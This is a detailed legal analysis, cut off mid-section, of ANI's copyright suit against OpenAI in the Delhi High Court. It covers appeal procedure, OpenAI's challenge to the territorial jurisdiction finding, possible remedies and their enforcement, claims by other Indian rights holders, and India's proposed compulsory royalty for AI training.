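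In *Ganga Bai vs Vijay Kumar & Ors*, two defendants had appealed only against a finding of the trial court. Justice Chandrachud (1974), writing for the Supreme Court, said the High Court should not have entertained their appeal. Everyone has an inherent right to bring a civil suit, he wrote, but "the right of appeal inheres in no one" (quoted on the legal blog lawweb.in, 2019). An appeal needs clear authority in the law. The Code of Civil Procedure allows appeals from decrees, which conclusively determine the parties' rights, and from certain listed orders, but not from "a mere finding".

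The Supreme Court of India (2019) returned to the distinction in a group of land suits involving the government of Andhra Pradesh, where it rejected the High Court's treatment of decisions on individual issues as decrees. According to the passage in lawweb.in's *Whether defendant can file cross objection if suit against it is dismissed* (2019), the state could not appeal against the dismissal of a suit brought against it. It could challenge an adverse finding through a cross-objection, but it did not have to file one to dispute that finding.

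ANI's case is a commercial suit, so section 13 of the Commercial Courts Act 2015 governs appeals and gives the losing party sixty days to appeal to a Division Bench. Courts generally read the section as allowing appeals from interim orders only if they are listed in Order XLIII of the Code or in a separate list for arbitration. Order XLIII lists the refusal of an interim injunction, which allowed ANI to appeal in September. It also lists certain orders returning a plaint because the plaintiff sued in the wrong court, but not orders refusing to return one. Even if Justice Bansal had rejected OpenAI's forum objection in a separate order, OpenAI would probably have had no right to appeal.

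### What a respondent may do

ANI's appeal made OpenAI a respondent. Under Order XLI Rule 22 of the Code, a respondent may defend the result below and also argue that a finding against it "ought to have been in his favour". It may also file a cross-objection. The rule is written for appeals from decrees, but Order XLIII extends it, as far as it fits, to appeals from orders. In 1976 Parliament added an explanation to the rule that covers almost exactly OpenAI's position, that of a respondent who lost on one finding but won the case because of another.

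In *Banarsi v. Ram Phal* (2003), the Supreme Court examined the 1976 change. It held that a respondent who wants a better result than the lower court gave must file an appeal or a cross-objection. A respondent who won outright can attack an adverse finding while defending the result, without filing anything. Since 1976, such a respondent may also file a cross-objection against the finding. The advantage is that the court can still decide the cross-objection if the other side withdraws its appeal or fails to pursue it.

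OpenAI did not need to file a cross-objection just to keep the injunction away. It could have argued at the hearing that the Act's limits gave the judges another reason to refuse one. Filing a cross-objection would suggest that OpenAI wants a ruling on territory even if ANI drops its appeal. It could also be ordinary caution, since careful lawyers put an objection in writing so that nobody can later call it abandoned. The record does not show which explanation is right.

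### Is it an appeal or a cross-objection?

Reuters calls the document a filing and 凤凰网 calls it an application. Neither gives its legal form, but the rules and the dates make a separate appeal unlikely.

The 60 days for appealing the July ruling ended on 22 September, not counting any time the law allows for obtaining a copy of the judgment. OpenAI filed on 21 November, 120 days after the ruling. In *Government of Maharashtra v. Borse Brothers* (2021), the Supreme Court held that courts may excuse delay under section 13 only in exceptional cases and only when the delay is short. A separate appeal would face two serious objections, that it came too late and that it attacked only a finding. ANI could ask the Division Bench to dismiss it without considering territorial jurisdiction.

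A cross-objection has a different deadline. The respondent has one month from the day it receives notice of the hearing date, and the appeal court may allow more time. The Division Bench issued notice on 15 September, 67 days before OpenAI filed. No published report gives the date OpenAI received that notice or mentions an extension, so a cross-objection could also have been late. However, the Division Bench has more freedom to accept a late one.

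OpenAI may instead have raised the point in its reply to ANI's appeal. Business Standard reported that the judges directed OpenAI to respond and listed the matter for 5 December, and OpenAI filed two weeks before that date. In a reply, OpenAI could ask the judges to reject the jurisdiction finding, much as it could in a cross-objection. But if ANI withdrew its appeal, an argument made only in a reply would normally end with the appeal, while a cross-objection could continue.

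### Why did OpenAI wait until November?

The procedure explains the timing fairly well. Between 24 July and 8 September, OpenAI had an order in its favour, so under the rule in *Ganga Bai* it could not appeal against the part of the reasoning it disliked. It also had little need to, because fair dealing defeated the training claim even if the Act applied.

ANI's appeal gave OpenAI both a way to contest the jurisdiction finding and a reason to do so. ANI is challenging the fair dealing finding, and it told Reuters that the appeal would show whether a company with such large earnings may rely on an exception meant for private use and research. If ANI succeeds, OpenAI will lose its main defence to the training claim, and the jurisdiction finding will start to matter. A defendant in that position would naturally want a second defence, and OpenAI had been contesting jurisdiction since 2025.

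The July findings are provisional, so OpenAI could have waited and argued territory again at trial. Section 105 of the Code would also let it challenge errors in interim orders when appealing the final decree, if they affected the result. ANI's appeal explains why OpenAI could raise the point in November, but doesn't fully explain why it wanted an answer before trial.

### What could a territorial ruling give OpenAI that fair dealing does not?

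OpenAI would have less to prove with a territorial defence than with fair dealing. To keep its fair dealing defence, it must show at trial that its use was private, that it counted as research and that it was fair, and ANI can bring evidence against each point. The territorial defence depends mainly on where OpenAI made its copies. The parties already agree that the servers are in the United States, though the location of OpenAI's crawlers could still weaken the defence. A court could accept the territorial defence without deciding whether ChatGPT harms the news business or serves the public.

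A ruling that the Act does not cover copying abroad would also protect OpenAI more broadly than the fair dealing ruling, which applies Indian law to OpenAI's copying but permits this particular use. Under the fair dealing ruling, OpenAI might have to defend itself again if it used the stored articles for something else or took its text from an unlawful source. Under a ruling on territory, neither fact would matter to a training claim under the Act, as long as the copying stayed outside India.

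That could spare OpenAI some scrutiny of its internal records, because a court need not examine how a company used its training data if the law does not govern that use. But ANI could still seek some of the same records to show that OpenAI's models memorised its articles, which bears on the output claim. There is no public evidence that OpenAI was thinking of its records when it contested the finding.

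The Division Bench could combine its answers on territory and fair dealing in four ways:

| | Fair dealing finding upheld | Fair dealing finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **The Act covers the US training** | The training claim fails for now, as it did in July. ANI can try to disprove fair dealing at trial. | The training claim becomes a serious threat. ANI must still show that an injunction is justified, and OpenAI can bring new evidence at trial. |
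| **The Act does not cover the US training** | The training claim fails for two reasons. ANI would have to overcome both. | The training claim still fails under Indian law, unless ANI proves that OpenAI made a copy in India. |

The output claim survives in all four cases because it concerns answers that ChatGPT gives to people in India. ANI failed to make out a prima facie case on that claim in July, but ANI can bring better evidence at trial. Only a successful challenge to forum jurisdiction could remove the output claim from the Delhi court. OpenAI's submissions treated jurisdiction over the two claims as separate questions.

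The right-hand column shows the most convincing reason for the filing. If the judges reverse the fair dealing finding, whether ANI has a live training claim depends on the territorial ruling. If they uphold it, ANI loses the training claim for now whatever they decide about territory, and a territorial ruling in OpenAI's favor would only make its position safer at trial. The filing therefore makes most sense as insurance against ANI's appeal, though OpenAI may also want the extra safety.

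The judges could also decide the appeal on the balance of convenience alone and leave both questions for trial. OpenAI would then keep its July victory, but it would still have paragraph 55 against it.

### Who would have to follow the Division Bench?

Under the usual rules of precedent, a single judge of the Delhi High Court must follow a Division Bench's ruling on a point of law. The Supreme Court described this duty in *Tribhovandas Thakkar v. Ratilal Patel* (1968). Another Division Bench that disagreed would have to refer the question to a larger bench. Lower courts in Delhi would also have to follow the ruling. High Courts in other states would not, though they might find it persuasive, and the Supreme Court could overturn it.

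Justice Bansal's finding has much less authority than a Division Bench ruling would. Another single judge in Delhi who disagreed with it could ask for a larger bench to settle the matter and point out that the finding was provisional. A Division Bench ruling for OpenAI would therefore remove the finding and also give OpenAI a rule to cite in any later training case in Delhi. That rule would bind the judge who eventually tries ANI's suit. OpenAI would clearly benefit from such a rule, but there is no direct evidence that this is why it filed.

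The rule would be strongest if the judges decided the meaning of the Act as a question of law. But they are hearing an appeal about an interim injunction and might give only a provisional view. In *State of Assam v. Barak Upatyaka D.U. Karmachari Sanstha* (2009), the Supreme Court held that tentative reasons in an interim order are not precedent. A prima facie view would therefore help OpenAI much less than a holding that section 14 does not cover copies made abroad.

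Later courts can still give cautious remarks more weight than they deserve, as Justice Bansal did with *Blueberry Books*. They could do the same with a provisional Division Bench ruling in this case, and that would help whichever side the ruling favoured.

### What could the filing cost OpenAI?

Winning on territory could keep OpenAI from getting a Division Bench decision that training is fair dealing. If the Act does not cover the training, there is no infringement to excuse, and the judges would not need to decide whether the use was fair. Justice Bansal's analysis would then be one judge's provisional opinion on a question that no longer affected the training claim. A Division Bench decision on fair dealing would help OpenAI if it ever trained models or stored training data in India. Indian developers that train in India would lose more than OpenAI without one, because a ruling about foreign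 servers would not protect them. The judges could avoid this by also ruling on fair dealing, in case they were wrong about territory.

Losing the challenge could leave OpenAI worse off than not bringing it, because paragraph 55 is only a single judge's provisional view. If the Division Bench fully considered the same argument and held that the Act covers copying abroad when the material came from India, single judges would have to follow that rule. OpenAI could then use the territorial defence in Delhi only by distinguishing its facts, persuading a larger bench or winning in the Supreme Court.

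The filing creates only part of that risk. If the judges reversed the fair dealing finding, OpenAI would have to make its territorial argument anyway to stop the training claim, and the judges might well reject it. The filing adds risk in the cases where OpenAI would have won without that argument. Judges who agreed with Justice Bansal on fair dealing, or who thought an injunction too disruptive, could have dismissed ANI's appeal without considering paragraph 55, but OpenAI has now asked them to consider it. If OpenAI expected the finding to do it no harm, it had little reason to take that chance unless it was very sure of its argument.

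## What could ANI obtain from OpenAI if the finding stood?

The jurisdiction finding provisionally removes one of OpenAI's defences to the training claim, but it does not make OpenAI liable. To win at trial, ANI would still have to prove that OpenAI copied particular ANI articles and defeat the fair dealing defence that succeeded in July.

If ANI did all that, it could ask for money and a permanent injunction. The money would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to delete ANI's articles, or to stop using models trained on them, could cost OpenAI far more, but the Delhi High Court would find such an order harder to justify and enforce.

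### What has ANI asked for?

The Delhi High Court's order from the first hearing in *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024) quotes two requests for immediate relief. One was for the ban on storing and using ANI's works, and the other would have required OpenAI to cut off ChatGPT's access to those works wherever ANI or its subscribers publish them. To comply with the second, OpenAI would have to recognise ANI's articles on many newspapers' websites, which is much harder than blocking one domain.

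Neither request includes deletion. That demand appears in the Delhi High Court's July judgment, which records OpenAI's objection to deleting ANI's works "held and stored in whatever form". OpenAI said this would give ANI its final relief before trial, so ANI evidently seeks deletion as part of the final relief in the suit. The quoted phrase could cover filtered and tokenised copies as well as the original text. ANI might argue that it also covers the models, but ANI would then have to prove that a model holds its articles, which OpenAI denies.

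ANI is also claiming damages. Its lawyer, Sidhant Kumar, put the initial claim at 20 million rupees, or $236,910, according to Claims Journal's *Indian News Agency Sues OpenAI for Copyright Violation* (2024).

That figure may have more to do with procedure than with ANI's losses. The Delhi High Court hears ordinary civil suits at first instance only if they are worth more than 20 million rupees, and smaller ones go to the district courts. Court fees in Delhi rise with the amount claimed, so a plaintiff who wants a High Court judge has a reason to start near the threshold. The word "initial" suggests that ANI may ask for more.

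### How much money could the court award?

Section 55 of the Copyright Act entitles a copyright owner to remedies for infringement by way of "injunction, damages, accounts and otherwise". Damages compensate the owner for its loss. An account makes the infringer hand over its profit from the infringement. Courts generally make the owner choose between the two.

#### The licence offer

The best evidence of a price so far is ANI's offer on 3 October 2024, about six weeks before the first hearing, to grant OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million. The press reported the damages ANI initially claimed as 20 million rupees, or $236,910, which implies an exchange rate of about 84.4 rupees to the dollar. At that rate the offer was worth about 633 million rupees, some 32 times the initial claim.

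The two sums measure different things, because the licence would have covered all of ANI's digital video, images, photographs and news, while the training claim concerns its articles. The $7.5 million was also an asking price, which OpenAI did not accept.

Justice Bansal counted the offer against ANI, as a sign that money could compensate it if it won at trial, whereas an injunction might do OpenAI harm that money could not repair. Adarsh Ramanujan, one of the amici, had similarly argued that money would be enough because ANI wanted OpenAI to take a licence. This reasoning suits past copying by a company that has since blocked ANI's website. It would be less fair to an owner facing continued copying, because the infringer could keep using the work and pay only if it lost.

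The same letter could help ANI after a trial. The Delhi High Court's 2022 rules for intellectual property cases direct judges to consider the licence fees an owner might have earned, its lost profits, the infringer's profits, how long the infringement lasted and how deliberate it was. ANI could present the $7.5 million as the kind of price it usually charges. OpenAI would call it an opening bid, and could ask what ANI's newspaper subscribers pay for the same articles.

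#### Losses and profits

ANI told the court that ChatGPT's quotations and summaries draw readers away from its website and reduce its advertising income. According to CMS (2026), OpenAI argued that ChatGPT sends traffic to ANI. Website records could help settle this, but any such loss comes from ChatGPT's answers rather than its training. The unpaid licence fee is the loss that follows most naturally from training.

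Indian law also has no equivalent of American statutory damages, which let a court award a sum within a fixed range for each registered work without proof of loss. ANI therefore could not claim a set amount for each article OpenAI copied.

An account of profits covers only the profit that comes from the infringement, not revenue, so it is less of a threat to OpenAI than ANI's description of the company to Reuters as "a corporation earning billions of dollars" might suggest. OpenAI has pleaded that ANI's content was a minuscule fraction of its training data. If the court accepted that, ANI's share of any profit would also be minuscule, unless ANI could show that its articles were unusually valuable for training.

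Section 55 limits the remedies against an infringer that did not know, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that the work was under copyright. This is unlikely to help OpenAI, because any large technology company knows that news articles are normally under copyright. A belief that training on the articles was lawful would not meet the test.

#### The time limit

Under the Limitation Act 1963, a copyright owner has three years from the date of an infringement to sue for compensation. ANI's suit first came before the court on 19 November 2024, so ANI may be too late to claim damages for copies OpenAI made before about November 2021. This could limit damages over GPT-4, because OpenAI probably gathered much of that model's training text before then.

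ANI could answer that OpenAI infringes for as long as it keeps an article, because the Copyright Act's reproduction right includes electronic storage. That would make the infringement a continuing wrong, for which section 22 of the Limitation Act starts a fresh limitation period at every moment. OpenAI could reply that saving the article was a single act and that keeping it is only the result. ANI might also rely on section 15(5), which excludes time a defendant spent absent from India, although it is unclear how that rule applies to a foreign company that was already serving Indians online. The time limit would not stop ANI from seeking an injunction against future copying.

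### Could ANI claim the copies themselves?

Section 58 provides a more unusual remedy. It treats all infringing copies, and any "plates" used to make them, as the copyright owner's property. The owner can sue to recover them or claim damages for conversion, which means dealing with someone else's property as if it were one's own.

The jurisdiction finding matters here because a copy infringes only if someone made or imported it in breach of the Act. A file that OpenAI created in the United States can meet that test only if the Act covers its creation. If the court held that the Act did, and rejected the fair dealing defence, ANI could claim to own files on American servers.

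Taking possession of a digital file means little in practice, so ANI would probably ask for deletion instead. CMS reports that OpenAI also said it neither owned nor leased the servers that hold the training data. A court could still order OpenAI to instruct whoever runs the servers to delete the data.

ANI might even argue that a model is a "plate" under the Act. In the text published by India Code, the definition covers any device used or meant "for printing or reproducing copies of any work", and ANI says that ChatGPT reproduces its articles. But Parliament was plainly thinking of printing blocks, moulds and copying machines. It is hard to imagine a judge accepting the literal reading, because section 58 would then make ANI the owner of a model trained on work by many other people, each of whom could claim it on the same basis.

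OpenAI would have a defence to damages for conversion if it had reasonable grounds to believe that its copies did not infringe. It can cite Justice Bansal's ruling for the period since July 2026. For earlier years, it can point out that no Indian court had considered the question and, in support, that counsel for both sides told the judge at the first hearing that this was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI in India. The defence does not prevent the owner from recovering the copies.

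### Could OpenAI or its staff face prosecution?

Infringement can also be a crime in India. Under section 63, anyone who "knowingly infringes" copyright, or helps someone else do so, faces six months to three years in prison and a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 rupees (up to about $2,400 at the 2024 exchange rate). The court may impose a lighter sentence if the infringement was not for commercial gain.

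Section 69 extends the offence to the people in charge of a company's business, unless they prove that they did not know of it or took all due care to prevent it. It also covers any director or officer who consented to the offence or whose neglect contributed to it.

ANI's suit is civil, so it cannot lead to a conviction. A prosecutor in a separate case would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI knew it was infringing. That would be very difficult after a High Court judge has found, even provisionally, that the same conduct was lawful. If an appeal court reversed that finding, OpenAI could still say it had not known before then that it was infringing. It would face a greater risk of conviction if it continued copying after a final ruling against it.

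However, a complaint could cause trouble even without a conviction. In *Knit Pro International v. State of NCT of Delhi* (2022), the Supreme Court held that police may investigate a section 63 offence without first getting a magistrate's permission, and that the accused has no automatic right to bail. The police could most easily reach employees in India, who may have had nothing to do with training.

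### What would a trial on training involve?

ANI prepared to seek OpenAI's records from the start. With its suit, it filed an application under Order XI of the Code of Civil Procedure, citing the rules for commercial cases on producing documents and answering written questions. The Delhi High Court issued notice on the application at the first hearing. The application still appears in the heading of the July 2026 judgment, which suggests that the court has not decided it.

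ANI's experts would have to search the training data for ANI's text to show which articles OpenAI used and where each copy came from. This takes a lot of work. In their American suit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* told the court in November 2024 that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on a similar search, using computers OpenAI had set up, and that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. OpenAI would certainly ask the Delhi court for confidentiality, since the choice and filtering of training data are valuable trade secrets. The court could limit access to named lawyers and experts, as it often does in commercial cases.

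Even then, OpenAI would have to let an opponent's experts closely examine how it builds its models, which could burden it more than damages of 20 million rupees. Legal costs could also be significant, because the interim application alone took 21 days of hearings and section 55 lets the court decide who pays.

#### The American duty to preserve data

OpenAI says it cannot delete ANI's articles because US law requires it to keep its training data while lawsuits there continue. It told the Delhi court this in January 2025, according to Reuters' *ANI's Copyright Dispute Exceeds Indian Jurisdiction, OpenAI Tells Court* (2025).

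The conflict is real, because destroying evidence can bring serious penalties in an American lawsuit. But it is narrower than one might think from OpenAI's argument, because a duty to keep data does not require a company to keep training on it. The Delhi court could order OpenAI to move ANI's articles to a sealed archive, use them only for litigation, and delete them once the American cases end.

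Trained models are harder to remedy because deleting an article from storage does not undo its effect on a model's parameters. OpenAI might have to retrain a model to remove that effect completely. The Act gives ANI little basis for demanding retraining unless the model itself contains a copy. If it doesn't, ANI would be asking the court to destroy something OpenAI made using an infringing copy, and section 58 gives the copyright owner the infringing copies and the plates, but not everything the infringer produced with them.

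### Could ANI enforce an order?

OpenAI would probably pay a judgment for 20 million rupees without much enforcement, because it could easily afford to and refusing would damage its reputation in one of its largest markets. Enforcement would matter more if the court awarded something close to the licence price, or ordered OpenAI to change how it trains its models.

#### In India

The Delhi court can seize a defendant's property in India to satisfy a judgment, including money that customers or payment companies there owe the defendant. It can also seize the property of a party that disobeys an injunction. But ANI would need to find assets that belong to the defendant company. The 2024 order names OpenAI Inc and one other defendant, while the July judgment names only OpenAI OpCo LLC. An Indian subsidiary is a separate company, so its office and bank account would not automatically be available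 to pay its American affiliate's debts.

In an extreme case, the court could order Indian internet providers to block ChatGPT. The Delhi High Court has made such orders against websites devoted to pirated films. It would be far more reluctant to block a general service, especially since Justice Bansal refused a much milder order partly because of the effect on millions of Indian users.

#### In California

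OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so ANI might ask a California court to recognise an Indian judgment. California's statute on foreign money judgments covers those that are final and enforceable in the country where they were given, but not fines or penalties. A provisional ruling like the one from July would not qualify.

OpenAI could resist recognition on several grounds:

- **The Delhi court lacked power over it.** California accepts a foreign court's power over a company that had an office in the country, if the claim arose from business done through that office. OpenAI's training did not. California also accepts it if the company appeared voluntarily, but not if it appeared only to contest jurisdiction. OpenAI objected at the first hearing, then argued the whole case because Justice Bansal would not hear jurisdiction separately. If its November filing concerns only the reach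 of the Act, ANI could say that OpenAI has now asked the Delhi court to decide the merits in its favour and so has accepted that court's power.
- **ANI agreed to sue elsewhere.** A California court may refuse to recognise a judgment that conflicts with an agreement about where to resolve the dispute. OpenAI could cite ChatGPT's terms of use, but probably only against a judgment on the output claim.
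- **The judgment offends American public policy.** OpenAI could say that American law treats training as fair use. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022), an American publisher used a similar argument against a French award over photographs of Picasso's works. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected it because the publisher's copying would not have been fair use anyway. OpenAI would start from a better position, since the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found training on books to be fair use.

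The public policy argument is probably OpenAI's best, though its strength would depend on how American law on training had developed by then.

An injunction would be even harder to enforce in California. The statute covers only money judgments, so ANI would have to rely on comity, under which courts may choose to respect each other's decisions. A judge would have good reasons to refuse, because ANI would be asking an American court to supervise, under Indian law, what an American company does with data on American servers, and possibly to order the deletion of evidence in American lawsuits.

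OpenAI might obey an Indian injunction anyway. It says it has blocked ANI's website since October 2024, so obeying a permanent order to keep blocking it would take almost no extra effort. It would be more likely to resist an order to find every ANI article on other websites or to retrain a model.

### Does OpenAI's growth in India weaken its position?

When ANI sued, OpenAI had little to lose in India apart from its users. It has since announced plans for offices there, first in New Delhi, in August 2025, and then in Mumbai and Bengaluru, in February 2026. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India.

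OpenAI's Indian revenue is harder to judge from those numbers. ANI told the court that OpenAI collects subscription fees from people in Delhi, but Justice Bansal noted that many Indian users do not pay. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month. The offer suggests OpenAI cared more about gaining users in India than about immediate income.

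OpenAI's offices and customers in India make an Indian judgment easier to enforce and harder to ignore. They do not change where OpenAI trained its existing models, so they do not affect its territorial argument.

Computing in India could change that for future models. In February 2026 OpenAI and the Tata group announced that OpenAI would take data-centre capacity from Tata Consultancy Services, starting at 100 megawatts and possibly rising to one gigawatt. OpenAI presented this mainly as a way to run its models in India for customers who need to keep their data there.

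If OpenAI also stored training data in those buildings, the Copyright Act would plainly cover the copies because they would be made in India. Winning on the jurisdiction finding would not protect that storage, and OpenAI would have to rely on fair dealing or a licence. The position would be less clear if OpenAI trained in India on data that stayed in the United States. But training normally requires the text to be nearby, and on Justice Bansal's reading, even a temporary copy on an Indian machine engages the reproduction right.

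Answering users' questions from Indian servers carries less risk than training the model there, because it doesn't require bringing the training data into the country. ANI could still object if the model itself contained its articles. OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep training and storage abroad even as it runs more of its service in India, and a ruling in its favour on territory would strengthen that reason.

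## Who else could sue or charge OpenAI if the finding stood?

Other Indian copyright owners could rely on the jurisdiction finding, because its reasoning isn't specific to ANI. If the Copyright Act can cover training in the United States because OpenAI took the material from India, they can make the same argument against OpenAI, Google or Meta. Reuters says the finding could expose global AI firms to lawsuits from Indian publishers.

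A committee appointed by the Indian government has proposed that AI companies pay a compulsory royalty on training. The proposal has stalled, but Parliament could adopt something like it whether or not the jurisdiction finding survives.

The most likely new claimants are members of the three industry bodies that supported ANI in court. The bodies themselves would have difficulty suing, because only a copyright owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, and a trade association is usually neither. Justice Bansal let the bodies argue only about the law, so his ruling contains no findings about their members' works. Each member would have to bring its own evidence, starting with proof that OpenAI copied a work the member owns.

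### News publishers

The Digital News Publishers Association intervened together with its members. Press reports in January 2025 named the *Indian Express*, *Hindustan Times* and NDTV among the outlets joining the case. If OpenAI copied these publishers' free articles from open web pages and used them only for training, Justice Bansal's fair dealing reasoning would cover them as it does ANI's.

However, a newspaper might have better evidence of harm than ANI. ANI sells its news mainly to other news organisations, which need a licence to republish it whatever ChatGPT does. A newspaper sells subscriptions to readers, some of whom may now ask a chatbot for the news instead.

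According to the Delhi High Court judgment, the association also told the court that training datasets contain copyrighted material extracted unlawfully and without a licence. This general allegation would become much more serious if a member could prove that OpenAI had copied articles meant only for subscribers.

Publishers have warned against reading the July ruling as general permission. The Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) advised developers not to violate copyright on the basis of "misinterpretations" of an interim order. The newspaper has a stake in the issue, but its advice is sound because the ruling is provisional and depends on the facts of ANI's case.

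### Book publishers

The Federation of Indian Publishers represents India's book trade, including Indian companies such as Rupa and the local businesses of international publishers such as Penguin Random House. When it sought to join the case, it complained that ChatGPT produces summaries and extracts of books drawn from unlicensed online copies.

The July reasoning fits books less well than news. ANI publishes its articles on a free website, but most publishers sell their books and put at most a sample online. If a developer has the full text of a recent novel, it has bought a copy, licensed one or found an unauthorised one.

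Textbook publishers could also make a stronger argument about competition than ANI. Justice Bansal found that ChatGPT and ANI do different things, and he counted ChatGPT's value in education as a public benefit. But publishers sell study guides for the same educational use, and a student who gets explanations and practice questions from ChatGPT may not buy one. ChatGPT's usefulness to students could therefore weaken OpenAI's defense against a textbook publisher, even though it helped against ANI.

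### Record companies

The Indian Music Industry represents record companies, which own sound recordings and often the rights in the songs too. Lyrics are literary works under the Act, like news articles, and they are the most immediate issue for a chatbot that mainly produces text.

Lyrics would probably be better evidence of memorisation than ANI's articles were. A popular song's lyrics appear almost unchanged on many websites, so a model is more likely to memorise them. Lyrics are also creative expression, so OpenAI could not answer that it had only repeated facts. GEMA won in Munich with this kind of evidence. An Indian record company that got full song lyrics from ChatGPT in Delhi could bring an output claim without needing the jurisdiction finding.

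Recordings would matter more in a case about models trained on audio. The fair dealing exception covers "any work" except a computer program, so a developer could rely on it for recordings too. But the Indian Music Industry argued that AI models use copies from unlawful sources or without a licence. The court made no finding about how anyone had obtained music belonging to the group's members.

### Why do pirated and paywalled copies matter most?

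Justice Bansal noted that ANI had not accused OpenAI of using unauthorised sources or bypassing a paywall. Intepat therefore lists the use of pirated and access-controlled sources among the questions the ruling leaves open. That question could decide cases over many books and subscriber-only articles.

The Digital News Publishers Association told the court that a defendant must have obtained its copy lawfully before it can claim fair dealing, but Professor Scaria told the court that section 52(1)(a) contains no such requirement.

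Justice Bansal's reading of the section is closer to Scaria's. But he also described, without criticism, the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that it was fair use for the company to scan books it had bought, but not to take books from "shadow libraries", which are large online collections of pirated books. IGAP Project, which supported OpenAI, argued that *Bartz* was different because Anthropic had kept the pirated books as a permanent library, while OpenAI uses its data only for training. A later judge could accept that distinction or treat the use of a pirate site as unfair in itself. The second view seems more likely to prevail, because fairness is a flexible test and a developer that could have bought a book has little excuse for taking it from a pirate site.

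Rulings in the authors' lawsuit against OpenAI in New York record that the company downloaded books from Library Genesis, a shadow library, and in 2022 deleted two datasets made from them. This gives Indian publishers a reason to ask whether the datasets included their books and whether OpenAI used them for GPT-4, though it proves neither.

Even so, a pirated book could be a poor test of the jurisdiction finding. Suppose OpenAI downloaded a Delhi publisher's textbook from a pirate server in Europe to a computer in the United States. OpenAI's fair dealing defence would be weak, but OpenAI would have taken nothing from India, so Justice Bansal's chain of events would not start there. The publisher could try to trace the chain back to whoever first scanned the book in India, but it would then have to show that OpenAI was responsible for a stranger's act.

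Subscriber-only news is riskier for OpenAI because both arguments could favour the publisher. If OpenAI's crawler got past the paywall of a newspaper hosted in Mumbai, it took the article from India without permission. Broadband India Forum, another intervenor on OpenAI's side, was too confident when it told the court that paywalls and crawler blockers keep such material out completely. Some paywalls load the full article and only hide it, and a crawler can ignore a request to stay away.

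A publisher with that evidence might not need the Copyright Act. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act 2000 allows compensation when someone accesses a computer, or copies data from it, without the permission of the person in charge. Section 75 applies the Act to conduct outside India if it involves a computer in India. So the publisher could sue over unauthorised access even if OpenAI persuaded the Division Bench that Indian copyright law doesn't apply to conduct abroad. But that claim would not establish that training infringes copyright.

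The table sets out how the two issues combine for different works. The sources are possibilities, not findings about what OpenAI did.

| Work and possible source | Did the developer take it from India? | Does the July fair dealing reasoning cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| News article on a publisher's free website | Yes, if the server was in India | Yes |
| News article behind a publisher's paywall | Yes, if the server was in India | Undecided |
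| Book from a foreign shadow library | No | Undecided |
| Lyrics from a foreign website | No | Possibly, if the site was free and had permission to show them |
| Recording copied from a streaming service | Depends on the server | Undecided, especially if the developer defeated copy protection |

### Have other owners sued?

LiveLaw called the July ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted works infringes, so no other training suit in India had produced a decision on the point by August 2026. The intervenors in ANI's case appear only as supporters.

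The better-known Indian suits over AI concern imitation. In 2024 the Bombay High Court restrained several platforms from offering tools that copied the singer Arijit Singh's voice. In 2025 the actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan sued Google and others in Delhi over AI-generated videos of themselves on YouTube, and asked for safeguards to stop such videos from being used to train other companies' models. The second request brings their case closer to ANI's, but they rely mainly on the right to control the use of their names, faces and voices, so they do not need to show where a developer stored a copy of an article or book.

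### Which other developers could the finding affect?

Justice Bansal's chain of events applies to any foreign developer that copies works from Indian websites and stores them abroad, whatever its size, business model or plans for Indian offices. Google and Meta also offer chatbots in India, so a claimant could make the same argument against them about answers appearing in Delhi.

Justice Bansal's reasoning is weaker against a company that offers no service in India. Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and an Indian start-up runs it for customers in Delhi. The developer only trained the model, and the start-up produces the answers. A claimant could still argue that the training data came from India, but could not point to the developer's own conduct in Delhi, the kind of link he used to support his finding.

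The chain must also start in India for each work, so a developer that used only foreign archives could escape it. Proof that one article came from a server in Mumbai would not bring the rest of the dataset under Indian law, because each article has its own copyright. A claimant with a large catalogue would therefore need the developer's records, and might struggle to win if those records were poor.

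Foreign publishers could also use the finding. The Berne Convention protects their works in India, so a British newspaper could argue that a developer had copied its pages from a server in India. It would have little reason to sue there unless Indian law offered it something that British or American law did not.

Indian developers that train their models in India have no territorial defence. If OpenAI won its territorial argument but lost on fair dealing, it could keep training in the United States on articles that Sarvam AI could not lawfully store in Bengaluru.

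### What has the government proposed?

A compulsory royalty could put Indian and foreign developers on the same terms. In April 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the Copyright Office, appointed a committee on AI and copyright. DPIIT's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, released that December, contains the committee's plan for AI training.

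Two of the committee's members also worked on ANI's case. Adarsh Ramanujan served as amicus, and Ameet Datta appeared for the news publishers and the music industry. The committee knew about the suit and decided that waiting for final rulings "may not be optimal".

Under the plan, AI developers would receive a blanket licence to train on every copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, but they would have a legal right to payment. The money would move as follows:

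1. A developer pays a percentage of the revenue from AI systems it trained on copyrighted works. A committee appointed by the government sets the rate, which courts can review.
2. A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, collects the payments.
3. The collective passes the money to member organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or books.
4. Those organisations pay the individual owners, including owners who are not their members.

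Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) points out that owners would have to register their works to be paid under the proposed license. A large news agency could do this easily, but a freelance writer might never hear of the scheme.

Developers would owe nothing until they launched a product commercially, according to IANS's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). This exemption would cover a start-up that was still experimenting, but not OpenAI, which already sells subscriptions in India.

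BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* reports that the plan also includes retrospective royalties, which would cover past training. OpenAI would resist paying for GPT-4, because on Justice Bansal's view its training was lawful without a licence. Parliament can create retrospective civil obligations, but a charge on conduct that was lawful and free at the time would invite a constitutional challenge. A charge on future revenue from existing models would be easier to defend.

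The licence would not cover pirated books, since it applies only to works that a developer has lawfully accessed. A publisher could presumably still sue over a copy from a shadow library, and the jurisdiction finding would matter in that suit.

#### Who supports it?

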